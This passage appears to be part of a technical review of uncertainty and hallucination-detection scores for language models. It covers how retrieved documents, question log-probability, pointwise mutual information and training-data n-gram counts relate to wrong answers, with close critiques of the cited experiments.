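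Soudani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on about 3,000 questions each from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA, with Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered without a document, with a random irrelevant document, with documents from several search systems, and with a document chosen as the right one. For each question, Soudani and colleagues computed the uncertainty scores from ten sampled answers and graded the most likely answer by exact match.

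On PopQA, the predictive entropy of Llama2-chat averaged 1.29 with no document and 0.34 with the right one. This drop is reasonable, because the right document often contains the answer. But an irrelevant document also lowered the average, from 1.29 to 1.11 for Llama2-chat and from 1.51 to 0.94 for Mistral. Better evidence can't explain these drops, because an irrelevant document doesn't help answer the question.

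Soudani and colleagues conclude that adding any context lowers measured uncertainty, but their TriviaQA results don't fully support this. An irrelevant document raised predictive entropy on that dataset from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. The measures that compare the meanings of the ten answers are more consistent. One, which roughly counts distinct meanings, fell with an irrelevant document for both models on all three datasets.

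The prompts may explain part of the fall in uncertainty. The prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, using either the document or the model's memory, while the prompt without one included only an instruction to answer the question. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so uncertainty could have fallen even if the models had not used the documents. The comparison between an irrelevant document and the right one is more reliable because both came with the same instructions. With Llama2-chat, the right document gave lower predictive entropy on all three datasets, which shows that the scores do respond to relevance.

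A relevant document doesn't always raise a newer model's confidence. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tests versions of Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 on questions that the model answers correctly both with and without relevant documents, and compares the generation log-probability of the two answers. The log-probability was significantly higher with documents for all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. On PopQA it was significantly higher only for Llama 4, and on Natural Questions it wasn't significantly higher for any of the models.

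### How uncertainty should respond to a passage

Soudani and colleagues set out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when the model receives a document. Each depends on whether the answer changes and whether the document supports it. The last column of the table gives the average semantic entropy of Llama2-chat on PopQA before and after adding a document. The search system Contriever supplied the documents, except in the last row, where they were random.

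| Answer | Document | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Changes | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

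Semantic entropy falls in all four rows with a retrieved document, so it satisfies the two axioms that require a fall and violates the two that require a rise. It also violates the axiom for unrelated documents, because it rises by 0.42. The other scores have similar problems, and Soudani and colleagues found no score that fully satisfies all five axioms. There are exceptions, such as on TriviaQA, where predictive entropy rose when a document led Llama2-chat from a right answer to a wrong one.

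The last row includes only questions on which the answer stayed the same, so it is consistent with the earlier result that irrelevant documents lowered average uncertainty on PopQA. Since uncertainty rose on these questions but fell on average across all questions, it must have fallen on those where the answer changed. When an irrelevant document changed a model's answer, uncertainty therefore tended to be lower for the new answer than for the old one, although the instruction to be brief may have contributed to the drop.

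The figures in the first four rows test the axioms less directly than they seem to. Soudani and colleagues decided whether a document supported an answer by checking whether the answer exactly matched the reference. If the model gave the same wrong answer twice, they counted the document as contradicting it. But a retrieved document may not mention the answer, and then there is no reason for uncertainty to rise. Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and for those uncertainty should fall.

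Even with the right document, which should supply any missing evidence, the semantic entropy of repeated wrong answers fell significantly on NQ-Open (from 5.57 to 4.84) and TriviaQA (from 4.90 to 4.64). The fall was not significant on PopQA, where the "right" document was only the opening summary of a Wikipedia page and may not contain the answer. The violation is probably real, but smaller and less certain than it appears from the results with retrieved documents.

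### Checking the answer against the passage

To repair the scores, Soudani and colleagues multiply each one by a factor that depends on whether the document supports the answer. Let $r_1$ be the answer from memory, $r_2$ the answer with document $c$, and $U$ the original uncertainty of $r_2$. The corrected score for question $q$ is

$$U_{\text{cal}} = \big(k_4 - k_1 E(r_1,r_2) - k_2 R(c,q,r_1) - k_3 R(c,q,r_2)\big)\,U,$$

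where $E$ measures whether the two answers mean the same and $R$ measures how well the document supports an answer, both from 0 to 1. They chose the constants by trying many combinations on a few hundred separate questions. In the best version, MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, supplies $R$, and the constants $k_1$ to $k_4$ are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

With these constants, the factor depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer. When the model keeps its answer from memory, the factor is 0.20 if the document fully supports that answer and 1.15 if the document gives it no support.

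With Llama2-chat and documents from Contriever, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-Open, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. These gains are large compared with most differences between scores. But the main comparison doesn't include MiniCheck's verdict by itself, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty score adds to the fact-checker.

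The gains also don't depend on satisfying every axiom more often. On NQ-Open, the share of repeated wrong answers for which semantic entropy rose went from 33.8% to 32.5% after the correction with MiniCheck. A version with a general entailment model increased that share to 40.5% but raised the AUROC only to 0.698.

Another version measured support using only the answering model's probabilities. It counted the answer tokens at which the next-token probabilities differed enough with and without the document. This slightly lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three datasets. A change in probabilities shows that the document influenced the answer, but the model may still have misread the document. Detecting that kind of error seems to require a separate check of what the document says.

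All five axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Suppose a faulty web page says Manchester United's stadium is Wembley, and a model that correctly answered "Old Trafford" from memory switches to "Wembley Stadium" after reading it. According to the axioms, the model's uncertainty should fall, because the document supports the new answer and contradicts the old one. The MiniCheck correction multiplies the uncertainty of this false answer by 0.30. If the model had kept its original answer, the correction would have multiplied the uncertainty of that true answer by 1.15.

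So the axioms describe a good detector of unfaithful answers, but a good detector of false answers only if the source is reliable. This restriction is serious for a system that searches the open web, but small for reading-comprehension datasets, where an answer is correct by definition if the passage supports it.

### When the passage lacks the answer

In extractive question answering, the passage always contains the answer. The experiments by Soudani and colleagues concern retrieval instead, so evidence that uncertainty scores respond badly to irrelevant documents doesn't show that the scores fail on extractive questions. Among the experiments above, only the SQuAD results from Kim and colleagues strictly test extraction, though the CoQA results come close.

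Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, studied how perplexity changes with the quality of the evidence. Four instruction-tuned models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, answered questions from SQuAD and from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. A search system chose the passages, so this is a retrieval experiment even though it uses SQuAD.

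In the first test, a model was prompted to make one unsupported change to an answer, such as altering a name or date. Supported and unsupported answers were matched by length, so that length alone was close to useless as a detector. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the model and dataset.

These figures probably overstate how well perplexity detects real mistakes. A model's own answer consists mostly of tokens it gives high probability, so replacing a date in that answer with a different one will usually raise perplexity. But when the model itself misreads a passage, it writes the wrong date because it gave that date a high probability. On 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers with human labels, the average AUROC of perplexity was only 0.584. Ansari and Agrahari take this as evidence that their main result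 isn't an artefact of the edits, but 0.584 is much closer to 0.5, the AUROC of guessing, than to 0.81. The RAGTruth result calls for some caution because, as with the HalluEntity biographies, other models had written the answers.

The second test used answers that the models wrote themselves when they received only the top-ranked passage. In two of the combinations of model and dataset, unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.29 for Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA and 0.20 for Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD. Ansari and Agrahari read the answers and found that the models often filled in a missing fact from memory, as with Old Trafford's opening date. In other cases the model declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question, which are easy to predict because they are already in the prompt.

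The exact values are uncertain because each combination had only 100 answers. Qwen2.5 gave 93 unsupported answers and only seven supported ones, and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.07 to 0.40. Both intervals are still entirely below 0.5.

In separate runs with two passages, the AUROC was 0.75 for Gemma and 0.76 for Qwen, and the share of unsupported answers was much lower. More text doesn't always help, since the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA was 0.63 with two passages and 0.62 with four. Low perplexity is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the retrieved text contains the answer, which perplexity alone can't establish.

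## Experiments on the probability of the question

A model can compute the log-probability of a question before it starts to answer. If this log-probability predicted errors, a system could fetch documents, switch to a larger model or decline to answer, without generating a bad answer first.

For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the prompt log-probability is

$$\frac{\log p(x_2 \mid x_1) + \log p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) + \dots + \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})}{n-1}.$$

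A tokenizer might split "Who wrote Hamlet?" into four tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. If the model gives "wrote" a probability of 0.02, "Hamlet" 0.01 and the question mark 0.6, the log-probabilities are −3.91, −4.61 and −0.51, and their mean is −3.01. In "Who wrote Gorboduc?", about an Elizabethan tragedy that few people have read, the title might get a probability of 0.00001. If the other two probabilities stay the same, the mean falls to −5.31.

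This formula doesn't include the answer, so if the model names the right authors on one run and Christopher Marlowe on the next, both answers get a score of −5.31. The score can be used to rank questions by risk, but it can't be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

This also limits the AUROC when answers are sampled, because even a score that ranked the questions perfectly by risk would give the right and wrong answers to the same question equal values. Greedy decoding produces only one answer per question, so this limit doesn't apply.

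### Separating the question from the rest of the prompt

Most prompts include an instruction as well as the question, and often worked examples or a passage. The formula averages over the whole prompt.

When the instruction is long, the mean log-probability of the whole prompt depends partly on the length of the question. Suppose a fixed instruction has 40 tokens with a mean log-probability of −2, question A has ten tokens averaging −3, and question B has ten averaging −5. Over the whole prompt, the means are −2.2 for A and −2.6 for B, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.4. This doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But if question C has 30 tokens averaging −2.9, its whole prompt averages −2.39, so it looks riskier than A even though its own tokens were slightly easier to predict.

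A passage interferes more because it changes from one prompt to the next. At the average lengths in CoQA, counting words as tokens, a difference of 0.1 between the mean log-probabilities of two passages outweighs a difference of almost 5 between those of their questions.

If the question comes last and starts after token $k$, the remedy is to run the model on the full prompt but average only over the question's tokens:

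$$\frac{\log p(x_{k+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_k) + \dots + \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})}{n-k}.$$

Text before the question still affects these probabilities. A passage about Shakespeare makes "Hamlet" easier to predict, and worked examples do the same for the question's format. Measuring how familiar the question itself is requires running the model on the question alone.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) measures how much of the perplexity difference between two prompts comes from the few pivotal words that differ between them. It adds up the perplexity differences at those words and divides by the total difference. The same calculation could show whether one question scores lower than another because of an obscure name or because of its punctuation.

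### The familiarity hypothesis

Improbable questions tend to concern things the model seldom saw in training, which is the main reason to expect more errors on them. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed a related hypothesis in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, that a model does a task better when the prompt's language was common in its training data. They first looked for their prompts in the training data of OPT, an open-weight model, but only 9 of the 108 prompts for a news-classification task appeared there word for word. So they used the prompt's perplexity as a stand-in for how often similar text had appeared.

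They collected roughly 100 to 180 wordings for each of nine tasks, mostly by having GPT-3 paraphrase a few handwritten ones and by translating the results into other languages and back. They averaged each wording's perplexity over up to 1,000 inputs and compared the average with performance.

With the 175-billion-parameter OPT, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy on the news task was −0.77, so prompts with more familiar wording tended to do better. Four of the seven classification tasks had a significant negative correlation, but for film reviews and offensive tweets the correlation was slightly positive. Some of the effect came from formatting. When the task was to translate a single word, prompts that put the word in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results. Among those prompts, the correlation with performance was −0.28 to −0.38, compared with −0.44 to −0.48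 across all prompts.

This is decent evidence that rewording an awkward prompt can help, but much weaker evidence that a question's probability can help detect errors, because Gonen and colleagues compared wordings of the same task and averaged over the inputs. A detector has to estimate whether "Who wrote Gorboduc?" is riskier than "Who wrote Hamlet?", and the averaging removes such differences.

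A question with familiar wording can still be hard to answer correctly. "What is the capital of Australia?" uses very common words, but a model might still answer Sydney. Less predictable wording can also make a question easier. One example question from Zhang and colleagues asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, "Published on Feb 21, 1848". The date is hard to predict, so it probably lowers the question's score, but it also gives the model an extra clue.

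*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) finds that hallucination is more likely when a question lacks specificity, contains negation, or uses words such as "he" that refer back to something. A vague question can be hard to answer even if each of its words is easy to predict.

### Predicting errors before the answer is written

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested the question's probability directly. Three instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), using greedy decoding and no source passages. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B.

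| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, mean log-probability | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.540 |
| Question, summed log-probability | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| Answer, mean log-probability | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.655 |
| Answer, summed log-probability | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.685 |

The question's mean log-probability was only slightly better than guessing at detecting hallucinated answers. The other two models gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.586 to 0.618 on TriviaQA and about 0.53 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.6 for scores computed from the prompt in open-domain question answering, and no measurable link between such scores and hallucination on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of the answer's mean log-probability was 0.16 higher than that of the question's.

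These figures may understate how well the probability of the question alone can detect hallucinated answers. Chen and colleagues put a 34-word instruction before each question and included its tokens in the score, so the length effect described above applies to these results.

The exception is the summed score on GSM8K, which did slightly better than the mean log-probability of the finished answer. I suspect this is mostly due to length, since every extra token lowers the sum and longer word problems tend to need more steps. The smallest model showed the same pattern on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, with an AUROC of 0.656 for the sum and 0.552 for the mean. Chen and colleagues did not test question length by itself, so this explanation is a guess.

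The paper's own method, Internal Confidence, also needs no answer, but it does need white-box access. It prompts the model with a yes-or-no question about whether it can answer the original question accurately, then takes a weighted average of the probability of "Yes" across the network's layers and the last few tokens of the prompt. On GSM8K it took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 9.8 seconds for the answer's perplexity. On the two factual datasets it was clearly worse than the answer's log-probability, but better than the question's.

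In an earlier comparison across 15 kinds of task, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*) chose the cut-off for prompt perplexity that best separated good from bad responses by Llama 2 7B in training data, then applied it to new prompts. Accuracy ranged from 50.4% on translation to 92.1% on turning data into text. Accuracy depends on the share of responses that are wrong, so the tasks aren't strictly comparable, but 50.4% is poor whatever that share is. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt averaged 84.3% accuracy but did not transfer well between tasks. A version trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

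A model's internal state after reading a question contains much more information about whether it will answer incorrectly than the question's probability does. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) examined what kind of information this is. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then averaged these states separately for questions the model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

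The experiments covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When trained and tested on TriviaQA, the score had an AUROC of 0.734 to 0.826. But a classifier that used only the text of the question, with no access to the answering model's internals, did better for five of the six models. Much of what makes hallucinated answers predictable on TriviaQA therefore seems to be the general difficulty of the question.

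The results reversed when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the classifiers trained on TriviaQA to questions about which country a city is in. The internal score reached 0.732 to 0.880, and the text classifier reached 0.663 to 0.710. On GSM8K, both were close to chance. These results suggest that the internal state reflects what a particular model knows, at least for simple facts.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a black-box version of the same task, in which a second model is given only the prompt and the name of the answering model and predicts whether the answer will be right.

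Once the model has processed the question, it also has a probability for every possible first token of the answer. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, trained classifiers on these probabilities and on internal signals from the same position. The best classifier used Falcon 40B's attention scores and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on questions about birthplaces. Classifiers using the token probabilities did slightly worse.

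Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence uses the same distribution whenever the answer starts directly with a name or value. It averaged 0.764 on TriviaQA, well above the roughly 0.6 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, though the models differed. How well a model predicts the question matters less for detecting hallucinated answers than how sharply the question narrows down the answer.

Models that reason before answering can also be checked later, during the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies a classifier to the internal states 48 tokens into the reasoning, using only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. The AUROC was 0.758, though only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Question difficulty could again explain the result, and the paper tests this with a separate set of questions.

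### Pointwise mutual information between question and documents

When the prompt includes documents, the question has two useful log-probabilities, one with the documents and one without. The difference is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question $q$ and context $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(q,c) = \log p(q \mid c) - \log p(q).$$

Suppose "What is the longest pier in the UK?" has a summed log-probability of −30 on its own and −18 after several documents about British piers. The PMI is then −18 − (−30) = 12. After documents about football, the log-probability might be −29, for a PMI of 1. Subtracting $\log p(q)$ removes the effect of unusual wording, so the PMI measures how much the documents raise the question's log-probability.

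Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed that a high PMI should go with a correct answer. If $a$ is the right answer, their proposition is

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid q,c)}{1-p(a \mid q,c)} = \mathrm{PMI}(q,c) + C(a,c).$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. $C(a,c)$ is the log-odds of that answer given the documents but not the question. The proof applies Bayes' rule and makes two assumptions:

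- Given the documents, the question is equally probable whether or not one also knows that the right answer follows it.
- If a wrong answer follows, the documents make no difference to the question's probability, which is just $p(q)$.

These assumptions are too strong when combined. Suppose the documents alone give the right answer a probability of 0.2. The question's probability given the documents is a weighted average of its values when a right and a wrong answer follow. The assumptions set these values to $p(q \mid c)$ and $p(q)$, so $p(q \mid c) = 0.2\,p(q \mid c) + 0.8\,p(q)$. This is possible only if $p(q \mid c) = p(q)$, which would make the PMI always zero.

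One can drop the first assumption and still reach a similar conclusion. With the second alone, Bayes' rule gives

$$1-p(a \mid q,c) = \big(1-p(a \mid c)\big)\,e^{-\mathrm{PMI}(q,c)},$$

so errors become rarer as PMI rises. But the second assumption is hard to believe. A model that wrongly names Llandudno Pier has probably taken the name from the documents, and documents about piers make a question about piers more likely even when the answer is wrong. In the example above, a PMI of 12 would imply an error rate of about five in a million. The proposition is better read as a motivation for the experiments than as an explanation of their results.

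When the order of the documents varies, a change in PMI need not produce an equal change in the log-odds, because $C(a,c)$ can depend on the order, though it doesn't depend on the question.

Liu and colleagues first compared different questions. They averaged each question's PMI over several document orders and divided the questions into thirds by that average. Accuracy tended to rise from the lowest third to the highest on both NQ-Open and ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions with long answers. This comparison doesn't separate PMI from the difficulty of the question or the quality of the documents.

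The second test kept the question and documents fixed. Each of 2,655 NQ-Open questions came with 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer. Liu and colleagues moved that document to different positions and compared accuracy at the positions with the highest and lowest PMI. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Accuracy at highest / lowest PMI (%) | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
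|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 54.0 / 49.3 | 52.1 / 46.9 | 50.3 / 45.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 71.6 / 71.3 | 69.0 / 67.7 | 64.4 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 68.7 / 67.0 | 64.9 / 62.6 | 57.7 / 54.0 |

The base version of LLaMA-3-8B gained about five points. The instruction-tuned version gained almost nothing with 10 documents, and with 30 documents it did slightly worse at the highest PMI. That was the only reversal in 18 comparisons across six models, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, though its size varies.

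The position of the relevant document probably explains much of it. Accuracy and PMI were both higher when that document was near the beginning or end of the list than when it was in the middle. Moving an irrelevant document changed neither. On ELI5, which doesn't mark any document as relevant, most gaps were below one percentage point, and six of 30 comparisons went against the expected direction.

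The values that Liu and colleagues report as PMI in these tests look more like the question's mean log-probability given the documents. They are all negative, which for PMI would mean that relevant documents made the questions less likely. This doesn't change the ranking in the order test, because $\log p(q)$ and the question's length are the same for every order, but it would matter in a comparison between different questions.

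PMI can still help choose the order of the documents. On 500 NQ-Open questions with 20 documents each, picking the order with the highest PMI raised the accuracy of the base LLaMA-3.1-8B from 47.7% to 51.3%. Putting the relevant document first, which requires knowing which one it is, gave 66.9%.

None of these experiments tests a hallucination detector. Liu and colleagues compare the average accuracy of groups of prompts and don't report how well PMI separates individual right answers from wrong ones. The order test gives a rough idea of how little differences in PMI within a question could help detection. With LLaMA-3-8B and 10 documents, a detector that used only whether a prompt had the highest or lowest PMI for its question would have an AUROC of 0.52. Differences between questions might be more informative, but measuring that would require a label and a score for every answer.

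*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) addresses the same problem more directly by training a small model to predict how useful each passage will be to a particular answering model. It then uses the highest predicted usefulness to estimate the answer's uncertainty. Unlike PMI, this method requires training examples from the answering model, but the predictor learns from whether a passage helped rather than from whether it made the question easier to predict.

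## A study that set log-probabilities against training-data counts

The familiarity hypothesis is hard to test with prompt log-probability alone, because that score only indirectly measures how much related text a model saw in training. Researchers can search the training data directly for the few models where it is public. Zhang and colleagues did this and compared the resulting counts with generation and prompt log-probability, on questions with and without a passage.

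### Rare facts and wrong answers

Earlier work had linked wrong answers to rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these documents mention both Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open-weight model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

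They also tested whether the documents caused the difference in accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the link between document count and accuracy, because on Natural Questions, people who could read the source page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

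*When Not to Trust Language Models* used the Wikipedia page views of the question's subject instead of document counts, since page views can be looked up without knowing the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and correctness was about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and 0.4 for the largest. Larger models did only slightly better on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a 6-billion-parameter model answered 15% correctly and GPT-3 answered 19%.

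Newer models show the same pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Among 16 of the models, parameter count and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variance in the references' accuracy. *LUMOS* compares multiple-choice questions about text in the training data with questions about later events. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 80% to 83% of the first kind right and about 44% of the second. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the second set excludes every question that any tested model had answered correctly in open-ended form.

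These results are averages over groups of questions, but a detector has to judge individual answers. It also can't use Kandpal and colleagues' count, which requires knowing the right answer. Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting only the documents that mention the question's subject, or only those that mention the answer. Neither count was correlated with accuracy when the subject and answer rarely appeared together. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' approach, which counts the words of the question and the words of the answer separately.

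### Searching 1.3 trillion tokens

Zhang and colleagues used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models, whose weights and pretraining text are public. According to the documentation for the study's code, *Occurrences Score in Training Data (OSTD)* by WWWonderer, these were the instruction-tuned versions, so they had also learned from some text outside the searchable corpus. The search excluded the corpus's books for copyright reasons.

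To search the rest, they built a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the tokens that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a binary search can find them in about 40 comparisons when the list has a trillion positions.

The researchers counted n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive tokens. They counted sequences of one to five tokens from the question, sequences of one or two tokens from the answer, and the answer as a whole. They also had GPT-4o list key phrases for each question, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto", and counted those.

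The simplest score is the average raw count. Zhang and colleagues list five three-token sequences for their question about the Communist Manifesto. "Manifesto", which is three tokens long, appears about 1.6 million times in the corpus and accounts for 94% of the five sequences' combined count, while "21, 1848" appears 4,649 times. An average of raw counts therefore depends mainly on the most common sequences, and an obscure name or date barely changes it.

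Their second score works like a very simple language model. It measures how often each sequence's last token follows the tokens before it:

$$\frac{1}{T-n+1}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\mathrm{Count}(g_t^{\,n})+\epsilon}{\mathrm{Count}(g_t^{\,n-1})+\epsilon}.$$

Here $g_t^{\,n}$ is the sequence of $n$ tokens starting at position $t$, $g_t^{\,n-1}$ is the same sequence without its last token, and $T$ is the length of the text. If "wrote" appeared 1,000 times and "wrote Hamlet" 20 times, the pair would contribute log 0.02, or −3.9.

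The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, but it makes the scores of missing sequences inconsistent. If "wrote Gorboduc" never appeared, it would contribute about −25. But if a sequence and its shortened version are both missing, the ratio is 1 and the contribution is 0, the highest possible value. About 21% of the four-token sequences in NQ-Open questions don't appear in the corpus, so roughly a fifth of the five-token sequences would get this highest value. Zhang and colleagues found that five-token scores did worse than three- and four-token ones. They attributed this to sparse data, and the formula probably made the problem worse.

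### How they ran the test

The models answered TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions without a source passage and CoQA questions with one. Each prompt began with a few worked examples. Zhang and colleagues sampled the answers at temperature 1 from only the most likely tokens, then labelled them twice, once by exact match and once by word overlap.

They discarded answers of fewer than two tokens, because such answers contain no two-token sequence to count. This probably removed many of CoQA's "yes" and "no" answers, which would make the test more strictly extractive. The results also don't cover the shortest answers, whose log-probabilities should be easiest to interpret.

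For each dataset, they drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers from those that remained, so that guessing would be right half the time. They trained classifiers on 80% of these answers, tested them on the other 20% and repeated the process with five random seeds.

The simplest classifier learned one cut-off on the generation log-probability. The researchers also trained small neural networks and decision trees. A decision tree sorts answers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the log-probability is above −0.5. A tree of depth 3 uses at most three questions per answer, and one of depth 7 uses at most seven.

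Some classifiers used only the generation log-probability. Others also used the prompt log-probability, the best count from the question and the best count from the answer.

### Each signal by itself

Generation log-probability had the highest AUROC of any single signal on all three datasets. Signals from the prompt were weaker, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on the open-domain datasets and nothing measurable on CoQA. The prompt results are for a group of signals made up mostly of counts, and Zhang and colleagues don't report prompt log-probability separately.

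On TriviaQA, the training-data counts only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. The questions' average three-token score differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.00003), but with thousands of questions, even a tiny difference can be significant. The two distributions overlapped so much that the score is little help in predicting whether the model answered a particular question correctly.

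The pattern for answer counts was less expected. Up to a point, answers that were more common in the corpus were more often right, but the most common answers were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorized or templated text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers another possible mechanism, in which the prompt supports one answer but the model gives another that has a stronger association in the training data. For example, a model may name Sydney as Australia's capital partly because Sydney is so common in that data.

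AUROC is a poor measure of such a pattern because it treats higher scores as always better or always worse. A decision tree can flag very common and very rare answers but not those in between, so counts could be more useful to a tree than their AUROC suggests.

### Log-probabilities and counts together

The table gives average test accuracy. "All signals" means the generation and prompt log-probabilities plus the raw counts.

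| Model and label | Dataset | Log-probability, one cut-off | Log-probability, depth-3 tree | All signals, depth-3 tree | All signals, depth-7 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, exact match | TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| | CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.705 |
| 7B, word overlap | TriviaQA | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.509 | 0.501 | 0.610 | 0.636 |
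| | CoQA | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| 3B, word overlap | TriviaQA | 0.724 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.732 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.585 | 0.602 | 0.551 | 0.548 |
| | CoQA | 0.665 | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.651 |

On TriviaQA, the 7B model's depth-3 tree with all signals beat the single cut-off by 1.9 percentage points under both labels. More than half of that gain came from using a tree, since the extra signals added only 0.8 and 0.6 points over a depth-3 tree without them. On CoQA, the extra signals added 1.6 and 2.0 points with the 7B model and 0.3 with the 3B model. Most of these differences are about equal to or smaller than the variation between seeds.

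NQ-Open is the exception, where the extra signals raised the accuracy of the 7B model's depth-3 tree by 14 points under exact match and 11 under word overlap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that counts help most when log-probability is unreliable. However, log-probability was also a poor signal on NQ-Open with the 3B model, and adding the extra signals lowered accuracy by 5 points.

The conclusion also depends on how the sequences are scored and which classifier is used. With the second, language-model-style score in place of raw counts, the depth-7 tree for the 7B model reached only 0.612 on NQ-Open under exact match, worse than the single log-probability cut-off. A neural network with raw counts also did worse than the cut-off, reaching 0.588.

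Zhang and colleagues added prompt log-probability and the two counts at the same time and did not test them separately, so even where all the signals together helped, the experiment can't show which of them was responsible. Nor can it show whether the question's probability adds anything to the answer's.

### Why the NQ-Open gain is doubtful

The exact-match test on NQ-Open seems to have been very small. Almost all the average accuracies are multiples of 1/165, as they would be with 33 test questions in each of five runs. If so, the single cut-off, at 0.642, and the depth-7 tree, at 0.733, differ by three questions per run on average. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.126 for the cut-off and 0.066 for the tree.

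With 33 test questions, only about 130 would have been left for training. A depth-7 tree can sort answers into as many as 128 groups, so it can nearly memorize a training set of that size. The depth-7 tree with all signals classified 95% of its training answers correctly, but only 73% of its test answers.

Zhang and colleagues offer a stability test in support of the counts. They trained 200 depth-3 trees on resampled NQ-Open data and measured the share of test answers that got the same verdict from every tree. The share was zero with log-probability alone and 0.06 with all signals, which would be two questions if there were 33 in the test set.

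The word-overlap results are steadier, with standard deviations of 0.045 for the cut-off and 0.032 for the depth-7 tree, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the extra signals may have detected something other than false claims. In one NQ-Open tree, a narrow range of two-token scores picked out 57 hallucinated answers. The examples that Zhang and colleagues print from this group are all just "Q:". The worked examples in the prompt introduced each question with this label, and the model had begun a new question instead of answering.

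Every such output has the same two-token score, −1.42, meaning that a colon follows about 24% of the occurrences of "Q" in the corpus. A tree can easily isolate these outputs by this score, but not by log-probability, which also depends on the question and ranges from −0.38 to −1.29 in the three printed examples.

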